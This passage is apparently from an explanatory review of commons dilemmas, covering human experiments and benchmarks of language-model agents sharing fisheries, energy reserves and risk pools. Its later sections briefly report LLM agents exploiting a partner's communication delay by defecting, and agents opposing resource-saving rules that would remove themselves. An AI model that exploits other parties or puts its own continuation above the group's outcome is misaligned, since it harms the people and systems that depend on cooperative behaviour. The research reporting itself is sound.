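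Language models do not always give the same answer, since they usually choose their words partly at random. But copies share the same probabilities:

| Chance that each robot picks two o'clock | Average number arriving | Chance that more than five arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 5% |
| 50% | 5 | 38% |
| 90% | 9 | 99.8% |

If five of the robots used another model that picked two o'clock only 10 percent of the time, the chance of overcrowding would fall from 99.8 to about 27 percent. Numbering the robots and telling the even-numbered ones to come at three would reduce it to zero, and neither remedy would change the robots' goals.

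Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan made a related argument about firms that rank job applicants in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). A firm may gain by switching to a more accurate algorithm, but if its competitor uses the same one, both firms make the same mistakes and can end up with worse employees overall. Choosing a model can itself be a social dilemma, since every user may prefer the best model even though the group would do better if some users chose different ones.

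Similarity can also help agents coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on different driving rules. One learned to move right for an ambulance and the other to move left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2. The result shows that variety is harmful where agents need to act alike, but not how often such a clash would arise by itself, because the researchers built it into the training.

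Some philosophers think similarity between agents could even solve the prisoner's dilemma. If an agent expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability *r*, its expected payoff is 3*r* from cooperating and *r* + 5(1 − *r*) from defecting. Cooperating is better if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Critics reply that an agent's choice does not cause the other's choice, so defecting still earns more whatever the other does. This is a disagreement in decision theory, but in practice an agent's training could determine which way it reasons.

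The third view therefore predicts that copies should do comparatively well in games where members need to make the same choice and badly where they need to make different ones, for instance when all of them read the same report about which of two servers is less busy. Mixing models should help in the second case even if payoffs, rules and messages stay the same. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) suggests that variety alone won't be decisive, since it also identifies the agents' learning, the groups they form and the scarcity of the resource as influences.

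Self-play makes the three views hard to tell apart. If copies of one model exhaust a shared resource, each may have followed its user's interest, or all may have misread a number in the same way. Replacing some copies with a different model of similar ability, while keeping all instructions unchanged, would help distinguish these explanations.

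## Whether talking and seeing each other's choices makes people cooperate

The three explanations predict different results, so researchers can test them by letting players talk, showing them what others do, or letting them fine each other, while keeping the rest of the game the same.

| Main cause of failure | Talk that binds nobody | Seeing others' choices | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private incentives | No effect, since breaking a promise still pays | Little effect if everyone knows when the game ends | Work if someone imposes them, but players won't pay to punish |
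| Uncertain expectations | Large effect where promises are believable | Helps if others are cooperating, hurts if they aren't | Work as reassurance, so players seldom need them |
| Private information | Little effect if nobody can check what is said | Helps, because players can tell cheating from bad luck | Work only if players know whom to fine |

### Eight players and a chance to talk

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) varied whether players could talk and whether they could fine each other in the common-pool game with eight players. The group does best when it puts a total of 36 tokens in the pool, but selfish players would put in 64. All players knew the payoffs, which were the same for everyone, so the game tests the first two explanations much better than the third.

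*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) summarises the results of experiments in which players received either 10 or 25 tokens per round. The number of tokens changes neither the best total nor the equilibrium, but it does change how much a player can gain by putting in more than the others. If all eight players put in 4.5 tokens, each gains 40.5. A player with 10 tokens can raise his gain to about 76 by putting in all of them while the others stay at 4.5, and a player with 25 can raise his to about 102 by putting in 20.

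After ten rounds without communication, some groups sat in a circle and talked before every further round, then returned to their terminals and chose in private. They learned only the group's total. Other groups saw what each player had invested and could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. Some of these groups talked once before the fines began. Six groups of experienced players held a meeting where they could agree on how much to invest and whether to have fines.

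| Treatment | Tokens per player | Share of possible gain | Share after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 10 | 37% | |
| No talk | 25 | −3% | |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% | |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | |
| Fines without talk | 25 | 39% | no improvement |
| One talk, then fines | 25 | 85% | 69% |
| Convention, group adopts fines | 25 | 93% | 90% |
| Convention, group adopts no fines | 25 | 56% | |

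A table in Ostrom (2005) gives 73 percent, rather than 62 percent, for repeated talk with 25 tokens. Once the cost of the fines is deducted, repeated talk does better than one talk followed by fines if the figure is 73 percent, but worse if it is 62 percent.

When they couldn't talk, players with 25 tokens earned slightly less from the pool than they could have earned elsewhere. Selfish players in equilibrium would have reached about 40 percent of the maximum gain, so selfish incentives alone can't explain the whole loss. Many players followed a rule of thumb, putting in more when the pool had paid over 5 cents per token in the last round and less when it had paid under 5, so the pool swung between overuse and recovery.

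Talk helped a great deal even though nobody could enforce a promise or see who had broken one. Players with 10 tokens exceeded the agreed amount on only 19 of 368 occasions. When the total was higher than agreed, the group scolded the unknown culprit. One player complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such remarks often got the culprit to keep to the agreement again.

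Temptation still mattered. Players broke their agreements 13 percent of the time with 25 tokens and 5 percent of the time with 10, even though the best plan was the same in both cases. If they had lacked only a plan, both kinds of group should have done equally well.

Players also fined each other often, although the incentive view predicts that they never would. Without talk, the fines cost as much as they gained. A few players who had been fined took revenge on those who invested least, whom they suspected of imposing the fine. The groups that agreed on their own fines did best and broke their agreements only 4 percent of the time, against 42 percent in the groups without fines. But there were only four groups with fines and two without, and more cooperative groups may have been more willing to adopt them.

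### Whether fines add anything

Later experiments disagree about fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, also used a shared resource in which the return changes with the total. Fines did not raise cooperation, whether or not players could make agreements, while agreements worked well without fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talk also worked better than penalties in a computer game where players collected tokens on a screen.

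Fines did work in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, possibly because players there can easily see that full cooperation means contributing all 20 tokens. In the common pool, the best amount is 4.5 tokens each, and players who haven't talked may not agree on who deserves a fine.

Ostrom reports that Marco Casari and Charles Plott made fines work without letting players talk. They copied a rule that villages in the Italian Alps used for centuries, under which whoever reports an offender receives part of the fine. Players could pay to inspect someone, and they kept the fine if that person had taken too much. In the stricter version, the group reached 94 percent of the possible gain, or 77 percent after the cost of inspections, compared with 28 percent in a game without inspections. This is good evidence for the incentive view, because the rule made enforcement profitable and moved the equilibrium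 close to the best total, and players behaved accordingly.

### When two players stay outside

Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and James Walker (2000) let only six of the eight players talk. The six learned the total amount taken by all eight, so they could not tell whether the two outsiders or one of the six had taken too much. Ostrom compares these results with those from groups where everyone could talk.

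| The two outsiders | Share of possible gain before talk | Share after talk | How often players broke an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all eight talk | −2% | 73% | 13% |
| Computer choosing 4 to 12 tokens at random | −9% | 69% | 15% |
| People limited to 4 to 12 tokens | 29% | 80% | 16% |
| People free to choose | −12% | 6% | 50% |

Talking helped little when the outsiders could take as much as they liked. The outsiders put in only about 10 tokens each on average, and if the six insiders had kept to 4.5 each, the group would still have gained about 90 percent of what was possible. Most of the damage therefore came from the insiders, who seldom reached an agreement and broke half of those they made. They had a reason to doubt that holding back would benefit them, and they could blame the outsiders for their own overuse.

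This result supports parts of all three explanations, because the outsiders had an incentive to take more, the insiders could not count on them, and nobody could see who was responsible. It also suggests that a few absent members can undo an agreement even if they do only modest harm themselves.

### How large the effect of talk is

David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 35 years of social dilemma experiments found that communication raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found an average effect of *d* = 1.01, meaning that people who could talk cooperated about one standard deviation more than people who couldn't. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who can talk cooperates more than about 84 percent of those who can't.

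The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face conversation but only 0.46 for written messages. Balliet also found a stronger effect in larger groups, and no clear difference between talking once beforehand and talking during the game. The stronger effect in larger groups fits poorly with Olson's argument, since a single broken promise is harder to notice in a larger group.

*Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, which combined 187 results, found effects of 0.51 for rewards and 0.70 for punishments. Talk seems to have a larger effect than either, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments. *Institutions and cooperation*, a larger meta-analysis of six decades of research, found that sanctions and communication raised cooperation more than the other features it examined. It also found that people cooperated more when their interests conflicted less, as the incentive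 view predicts.

Talking also helps people other than students cooperate. In Colombia, Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran a version of the common-pool game with villagers who depend on forests, asking them how many months a year they would spend gathering wood. They reached 58 percent of the best possible earnings without talking and 76 percent with it. Talking helped less in groups with large differences in wealth.

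In a related experiment, five groups of villagers could talk, while five others had a rule limiting each person's harvest to the amount that was best for the group. Each villager under the rule had a one in sixteen chance of being inspected per round. The groups with the rule harvested more than the groups that talked. Ostrom takes this as support for the idea that outside rules can weaken people's willingness to hold back, but such rare inspections also gave villagers little incentive to follow the rule.

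People don't always need to talk to cooperate. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), groups of people harvested apples alongside a program that took too many. The groups preserved most of the trees without talking, and talking improved their results only modestly.

### Promises, group identity or a shared plan

Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five ways talking may help people cooperate. It can create a group identity, help players understand the game, show who is cooperative, let them make commitments, and strengthen norms. Several of these may happen at once.

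In *Covenants without Swords*, Bicchieri (2002) argues that norms explain why talking increases cooperation better than group identity does. On her view, talk reminds people of rules they already follow in daily life, such as keeping one's word. A sense of belonging does not seem to be enough, because Robyn Dawes, Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee found in 1977 that groups discussing an unrelated topic cooperated hardly more than groups that did not talk at all.

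A shared plan probably matters more in the common pool than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperative choice is obvious. Steven Hackett, Edella Schlager and Walker gave four players 24 tokens each and the other four 8 each, so the players had to agree on how to divide the pool as well as on the best total. The players still came close to the best total after talking. But talk also helps in much simpler games, so it can't work only by letting players explain the game to one another.

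He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to measure several of these influences separately. Talking face to face raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attributed about 74 percent of this increase to players judging how cooperative the other person was and acting on that judgement. This would help explain why written messages, which don't convey a face or a tone of voice, work less well.

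It also complicates the distinction between uncertain expectations and private information. Whether someone tends to cooperate is private information, but a conversation can reveal some of it without any proof, and players who have judged their partner know better what to expect. Judging one partner is easier than judging seven, so the 74 percent figure may not apply to larger groups.

### News of choices and news of earnings

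Cooperation also depends on what players see between rounds. *Transparency and Cooperation in Repeated Dilemma Games* (Lenka Fiala and Sigrid Suetens, 2017) combined results from experiments on public goods and on competing firms. Showing players what each group member had chosen tended to raise cooperation, but showing them what each had earned reduced it.

The payoffs in the public goods game may explain why. If three of the four players contribute everything and one free rides, a list of contributions shows that most of the group is cooperating. A list of earnings shows that the free rider earned the most, and players who copy the top earner will stop contributing. Anyone who knows the rules can work out either list from the other, so the difference in effect must come from what players notice or compare themselves with.

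José Apesteguia's *Does Information Matter in the Commons?* (2006) compared players who knew how payoffs arose in a common-pool game with players who had to learn from their results. The two groups used the pool to about the same extent, so not knowing how payoffs arise doesn't seem to cause overuse.

Seeing others' choices can also do harm. In *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* (Janssen, 2013), players who had more information about one another used up the resource faster in the first round. Most people in such games cooperate only if others do, so seeing others take too much early on can lead them to do the same. But when players could talk, those with less information found it harder to develop effective rules. Seeing others' choices helps players check whether everyone is keeping an agreement, but it may be harmful before they have made one.

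### A danger that begins at an unknown point

Sometimes nobody knows the missing fact. *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied groups that suffer a large loss unless their contributions reach a threshold.

In a simplified example, ten players can each contribute up to 20 tokens, and they lose 1 for each token they contribute. If the total falls short of the threshold, everyone loses 50.

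- **The threshold is known to be 150.** If the others contribute 135, a player who contributes 15 pays 15 to avoid a loss of 50. Full success is an equilibrium, and so is total failure, because nobody can reach 150 alone. This is an assurance game.
- **The threshold is equally likely to be any number from 101 to 200.** An extra token reduces the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. That is worth 0.5 to its owner, less than the token costs, but 5 to the group. Each player does best to contribute nothing, as in a prisoner's dilemma.
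- **The threshold is equally likely to be any number from 141 to 160.** An extra token within this range reduces the danger by five percentage points, which is worth 2.5 to its owner. Contributing 16 each, enough to be safe, is an equilibrium again.

With these numbers, the change happens when the range is about 50 tokens wide. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the loss is equally likely to be 25 or 75, a player who cares about the average still does best by helping to reach a known threshold.

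Barrett and Dannenberg's groups behaved much as the theory predicts. They usually avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold, even if they did not know how large the loss would be. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, cooperation collapsed, even though players could make proposals and pledges beforehand. In a second study in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour differed markedly between narrow and wide ranges.

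The private-information view does not apply here because these players had no secrets from one another. They lacked a fact about the world, and without it their situation changed from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In such a case, better science could restore cooperation, but more talk would not.

### Users who change the game

Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, objects to treating the rules of a dilemma as fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police keep the two prisoners apart, but fishermen and farmers can meet, appoint a guard and agree on penalties. Whether they can change their situation varies from place to place, and she thinks researchers should find out instead of assuming that they can't.

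She and her colleagues screened over 500 case studies and analysed 44 groups of fishermen and 47 irrigation systems in detail. She had hoped to find the particular rules that lead to success. But there were 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about how much they may take, and none was reliably associated with success. She therefore looked for more general features of systems that had lasted, which she called design principles:

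1. The limits of the resource, and who may use it, are clear.
2. Rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also bear more of the cost.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Those who watch the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make rules.
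8. Large systems have several layers of organisation.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed about a hundred studies that assessed these principles, and two-thirds supported them. The principles combine remedies from all three explanations. Penalties change incentives, monitoring reveals hidden actions, and both assure users that others are keeping to the rules. Their success is therefore weak evidence about which cause matters most.

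One objection is that surviving commons are a selected sample. A fishery that collapsed a century ago has no users left to interview, and researchers may prefer to study commons that still work. Some features that survivors share might have been just as common among the failures. Ostrom compared lasting systems with failed ones, but she could include only failures that someone had described.

Larger surveys reduce this problem. In Nepal, Wai Fung Lam found that farmer-run irrigation systems were in better repair, produced more crops and delivered more water to the farthest fields than government-run ones, after allowing for differences in the environment. A later study of 229 systems confirmed the advantage. In a study of 178 groups of forest users, those that monitored more had denser forests, though people may take more trouble to guard a forest that is already in good condition.

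In *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management across Contexts*, Tara Slough, Daniel Rubenson and colleagues (2021) avoided the selection problem by introducing monitoring by local people in 400 randomly chosen communities in six countries and comparing them with 347 others. Monitoring modestly reduced use of the shared resource. This supports one of Ostrom's principles, but the size of the effect suggests that monitoring accounts for only part of the difference between successful and failed commons.

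### What the three explanations can account for

In the common pool, talk nearly eliminated the loss when players had 10 tokens, even though it left every payoff unchanged. The incentive view is therefore wrong about talk if it assumes that people care only about money. But incentives clearly matter, since players broke more promises when cheating paid more, and groups gave up when an uncertain threshold made each contribution unprofitable.

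Uncertainty about what others will do explains more of the results, but not on its own. If a selfish player is certain that the others will hold back, he does best by taking more from the common pool, so greater certainty should make him less cooperative. Talking can therefore increase cooperation only if many players also dislike breaking a promise or cheating people who keep theirs. Such players prefer to cooperate when others do, which makes the common pool an assurance game for them even if the payoff table describes a different game.

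These experiments largely leave the private-information view untested, because nearly all the players knew the same facts about the game. Hidden actions made agreements harder to keep when two players stayed outside the agreement. But players who could not verify any promises often kept their agreements, so verification isn't always necessary. An experiment that gave each player different relevant facts would be a fairer test of the private-information view.

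## Whether AI agents exhaust a shared resource, and why

Language models have played games much like the common pool with eight users, usually with a resource that grows back. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known one, GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake, a pasture or a river.

### Five agents and a lake

The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, learn what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. Once fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock is permanently lost. From a full lake, each agent can catch 10 tons every month, because the 50 tons left grow back to 100. A run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months.

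| Model | Successful runs | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Most of the eight weakest models emptied the resource almost immediately, which left each agent with about 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught over the year.

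Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. If the other four agents take 10 tons each, the fifth can grab the remaining 60, but that is only half of what it would catch over the year through restraint. Smaller excesses also leave an agent worse off. An agent that takes 15 tons in the first month gains 5, but the lake recovers only to 90 and then supports 9 tons each, so the agent loses 11 tons over the rest of the year. An agent gains from overfishing only near the end of the year, or if the others are going to empty the lake anyway. For most of the year the game is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

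Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their actions. This fits well with the finding that the models did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, even though all three follow the same mathematics and so create identical incentives. With the lake, the models have to track only fish, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass.

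Agents also kept the resource going significantly longer when they had to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a form of moral reasoning called universalization. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) quotes the sentence added to prompt this reasoning, which warns that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The agents therefore received the result of a calculation as well as a moral hint, and the improvement doesn't show which of the two they needed.

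Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent, and 62 percent of what they wrote was negotiation. But agreements were fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. Human groups had a similar problem when two players stayed out of the conversation.

### What newer models do

The models originally tested in GovSim are now several generations old. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced GovSim's results, including the advantage of larger models. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models in a variant of GovSim's lake scenario. Most were small, inexpensive versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In this variant, each agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out if its savings can't cover a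 shortfall.

Even when the lake could supply 50 tons a month and the group needed only 35, the newer groups kept the fishery going for 12 months in only 72.5 percent of runs. In 52.5 percent of runs, they did so without anyone starving. The 72.5 percent is higher than GPT-4o's success rate, but GPT-4o's rate also includes the pasture and river, which were harder.

In other runs, agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The share of runs in which nobody starved rose to 75 percent when fish were plentiful, though the increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28 tons a month, the share was 0 percent without laws and 2.5 percent with them.

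Four agents need exactly 28 tons, so removing one member early would have balanced supply and demand. The agents saw this and often proposed such laws, but when the preview of a law named the member to be removed, only 1.6 percent passed. Self-interest was one reason, since in seven of the eight models, agents supported their own removal rule less often when it turned out to remove them instead of someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B agents supported their rule 3 percent of the time when it removed them and 85 percent when it removed another member.

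Timing also affected whether a law passed. Rehm held repeated votes on the same law, varying only when it would take effect. It passed 8 percent of the time if it removed a named agent immediately, and 55 percent of the time if the removal came later and the preview showed no victim. Battaglini and Palfrey's community of ten faces the same difficulty with its random draw. A treasury of 100 tons largely avoided the problem, raising the share of runs without starvation to 27.5 percent, nearly always with all five members still present.

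### Four users and an energy reserve

The agents in GovSim can talk and see each other's catches. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues removed both abilities in an experiment reported in July 2026. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each manage electricity for a user who has a surplus by day, as with solar power, and needs electricity at night. Each agent is told to keep its own user supplied for as long as the run lasts. It is also told that heavy use lowers the shared reserve's future capacity for everyone, but it is not asked to preserve the reserve or to cooperate.

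Each agent has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) during the day to put into its own battery or the shared reserve. Its user needs 10 kWh at night, and the agent can switch off up to 3 kWh of that use. An agent that puts everything into its own battery and switches nothing off is still 2.75 kWh short, so if all four agents do this, they need 11 kWh from the reserve. If the reserve runs short, they buy expensive power from the grid.

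The reserve holds 60 kWh, starts at 30 and refills each day by

*r* × reserve × (1 − reserve ÷ 60)

The refill is largest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. The experiment changes only the refill rate, *r*, which also changes the peak refill. Each combination of model and refill rate has ten runs of 24 rounds, and the agents don't know when a run will end.

The main measure is the reserve gap, the average shortfall below half full, the level at which the reserve refills fastest. A gap of 0 means the reserve never closed below that level, and a gap of 1 means it was always empty.

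| Demand ÷ peak refill | Peak refill (kWh) | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy until demand exceeded the peak refill, then overdrew it. When demand was 1.2 times the peak, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs, typically between rounds 14 and 20. At least 93 percent of grid purchases at that demand came in the second half of the run, so the agents mostly harmed their own later supply.

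A small cut in demand would have prevented this. At 1.2 times the peak, demand exceeded the refill by 1.83 kWh a night. If each agent had cut about 0.5 kWh of its 3 kWh of flexible use, the reserve would have held roughly steady.

### Impatience, incentives or expectations

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare these results with two calculated benchmarks. In both, a kilowatt-hour from the grid is a loss of 1 and a kilowatt-hour switched off is a loss of one half. In the planner benchmark, one decision maker picks a common policy that minimises the losses of all four users. For the open-access benchmark, the researchers look for an approximate equilibrium in which each user's policy minimises only that user's losses, given what the others do.

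The answers depend on the discount factor. At 0.95, service ten rounds later counts about 60 percent as much as service now, and at 0.90 it counts about 35 percent. The planner preserves the reserve at either value. Selfish users do so only if they are patient enough:

| Discount factor | Open-access gap at 1.1 | Open-access gap at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 |
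| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| 0.94 or higher | 0 | 0 |

The experimenters call the agents' behaviour a "coordination failure", meaning that independent choices caused harm the group could have avoided. The strict sense is narrower and requires the group to be in an equilibrium that is worse than another available one. At 0.95, keeping the reserve is an approximate equilibrium, but the calculation does not establish whether draining it is also one. The experiment also does not show that agents drained the reserve because they expected the others to.

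An incentive trap explains the depletion no better if the agents have a discount factor of 0.95, because selfish users would then preserve the reserve without outside pressure. With a discount factor of 0.90, however, selfish users drain a reserve that an equally impatient planner would save, which is the trap Gordon described. Nobody knows how much weight the models give to later rounds. But they are told to maintain supply for as long as the run lasts, which gives them no reason to discount the future steeply, so short-sightedness is the more plausible explanation.

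Grok's results suggest an even simpler explanation than impatience, which is that it covered each night's need without planning for the reserve at all. An agent following this rule would store its whole surplus, switch nothing off and request whatever it still lacked every night. Under the experiment's equations, four such agents produce gaps of about 0.36 and 0.58, almost exactly Grok's figures. In an extra condition, where the reserve refilled faster but demand was also higher, the rule gives a gap of about 0.72. Grok's was 0.717, while the benchmark's impatient selfish users had a gap of only 0.193. GPT and Gemini had smaller gaps than the rule produces, but in the extra condition their gaps of 0.63 each were still much larger than the benchmark's.

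Greater reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap at 1.2 fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while the gaps for GPT and Grok hardly changed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. One way to separate these explanations is to give an agent partners whose behaviour never changes, so that it can learn what to expect.

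### Paying the same whatever the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) used a different game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. If every player gives 20, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when *p* is below one half and by contributing exactly 120 when *p* is above one half.

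Six copies of the same model played at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

All the models except Grok gave about 20 at every positive risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups reached the target at a risk of 90 percent and none did at 10 percent. Dislike of risk might explain why a model pays at 10 percent, but not why it pays at zero, where a contribution helps nobody. When told that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk but still gave about 20 at 10 percent.

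When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which plan paid more at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the answer, so misunderstanding the game does not fully explain their choices.

When the five other players were scripted never to contribute, one player could not reach the target, so the best choice was to give nothing. Qwen and Grok each gave away about 30 of their 40 units, more than a third of that after the target had become impossible. In 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models found the exact best response in 186, and each time that was the equal share. The models seem to cooperate out of habit, which is sometimes the best choice. Grok 4.3 may also have handled the energy reserve out of habit, in response to a prompt about keeping the power on instead of one about a shared target.

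Habits that work in a group of identical models can fail when different models are mixed. Groups of six Geminis never missed the target, but groups of five Geminis and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. After nine rounds of equal shares, the pool is still 12 units short, which is one more round of equal shares, and Qwen usually contributes nothing in the last round. Mixing models may help robots that need to spread out their charging times, but here success depended on every agent doing the same thing.

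### Hundreds of agents

Asking a language model for every decision in a large group takes a lot of compute, so in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in words and translate them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for one that served the individual. The 9,216 resulting programs played a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game in groups of 4 to 256. The programs could not communicate, and they received only the number of members who had cooperated in earlier rounds.

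In the common-pool game, groups of 64 using only Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved only about half of the possible welfare, although its strategies did well in groups of four. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies kept the resource in good condition at every group size, but both did worse as selfish strategies became more common.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of others who earn more. Welfare runs from 0 (the worst possible group result) to 100 (the best).

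| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4: group-minded users | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Groups of 4: welfare | 65 | 57 | 91 |
| Groups of 64: group-minded users | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Groups of 64: welfare | 4 | 23 | 15 |

Cooperative users are more likely to outperform others when groups are small. If half of all users are group-minded, one in sixteen random groups of four contains only group-minded users, who can earn more than users elsewhere. A random group of 64 will almost never contain only group-minded users. In the public goods game, the temptation to withhold contributions also grows with group size, because each unit contributed returns 0.5 to the giver in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. This is Olson's argument about large groups, and it applies here even if no agent reasons about incentives, because users choose their agents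 by results.

The effect depends on whom users copy as well as on how many share a resource. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players but varied the population they were drawn from. When the whole population was a single group, imitation favoured Qwen, because whoever gives least always earns the most in their group. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because an agent in a successful group could earn more than a free rider in a failed one.

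### Slow replies

Threats of retaliation can sustain restraint, as in the two-country fishery, but only if retaliation comes quickly enough. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had two agents play a one-minute prisoner's dilemma in which each could switch between cooperating and defecting once a second. Each switch took effect, and became visible to the other agent, only after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. With a 5-second delay, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 per second instead of 3 for at least 5 seconds before retaliation takes effect, a gain of at least 10.

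Agents running on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 exploited slow replies from their partners. Their instructions told them about the delay and asked them to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest this tactic. One agent interpreted its partner's slow response as patience and defected. Mutual cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer cycles of exploitation and revenge. They reproduced the same pattern with a simple program that usually copies the other player's last move and, when it doesn't, defects more often as the delay grows.

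The experiment shows that timing alone can change how two agents treat each other, but it was small, with ten trials per delay. The agents were also assigned an agreeable, careless and anxious personality. With a 20-second delay, they could respond only about three times a minute, so some of the recovery may reflect how few responses were possible.

### People and language models in one orchard

The groups of people who harvested apples beside a greedy program mostly kept their trees. A tree regrows apples unless someone takes its last one. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues gave groups of GPT-4 agents the same six trees, and in nine scenarios of increasing difficulty the researchers also removed apples at random.

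Human groups did better than GPT-4 groups throughout. Without communication, the GPT-4 groups did much worse as the scenarios became harder. Communication helped them more than it helped people, but they still did worse. The GPT-4 groups typically exhausted the orchard within 250 steps, while human groups in a version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth still had about 60 percent of the trees at the end. People and agents picked apples at similar rates, so the human groups probably kept more trees because they tended to leave the last apple on each one.

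Both people and agents mainly reported what they saw and talked little about agreements, so people's advantage doesn't seem to come from better bargaining. The comparison also favoured people because they watched the orchard on a screen, while GPT-4 received a written description of its surroundings. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its failure is weak evidence of how current models would do in the same orchard.

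### Crawlers on public websites

Outside the laboratory, AI companies already compete for a shared resource when their crawlers, programs that download web pages, collect training data. Willis and colleagues cite small code-hosting sites that went offline because crawlers flooded them with requests, much as a deliberate attack would.

Any site that gives its content away, such as Wikipedia, can face this problem. The articles are a public good, but the server capacity is a common-pool resource. A company that crawls the site faster gets newer data and pays almost none of the site's costs, while everyone else has to wait, as with Nagle's packets.

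This evidence supports the incentive view, but it concerns companies rather than AI agents. A crawler's operator sets its schedule, possibly without using a language model. Some of the load is also duplication. If ten companies each download the same site, one shared copy could replace nine of the downloads without any company losing data, provided they all trusted the copy to be complete and up to date.

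### What invented games can show

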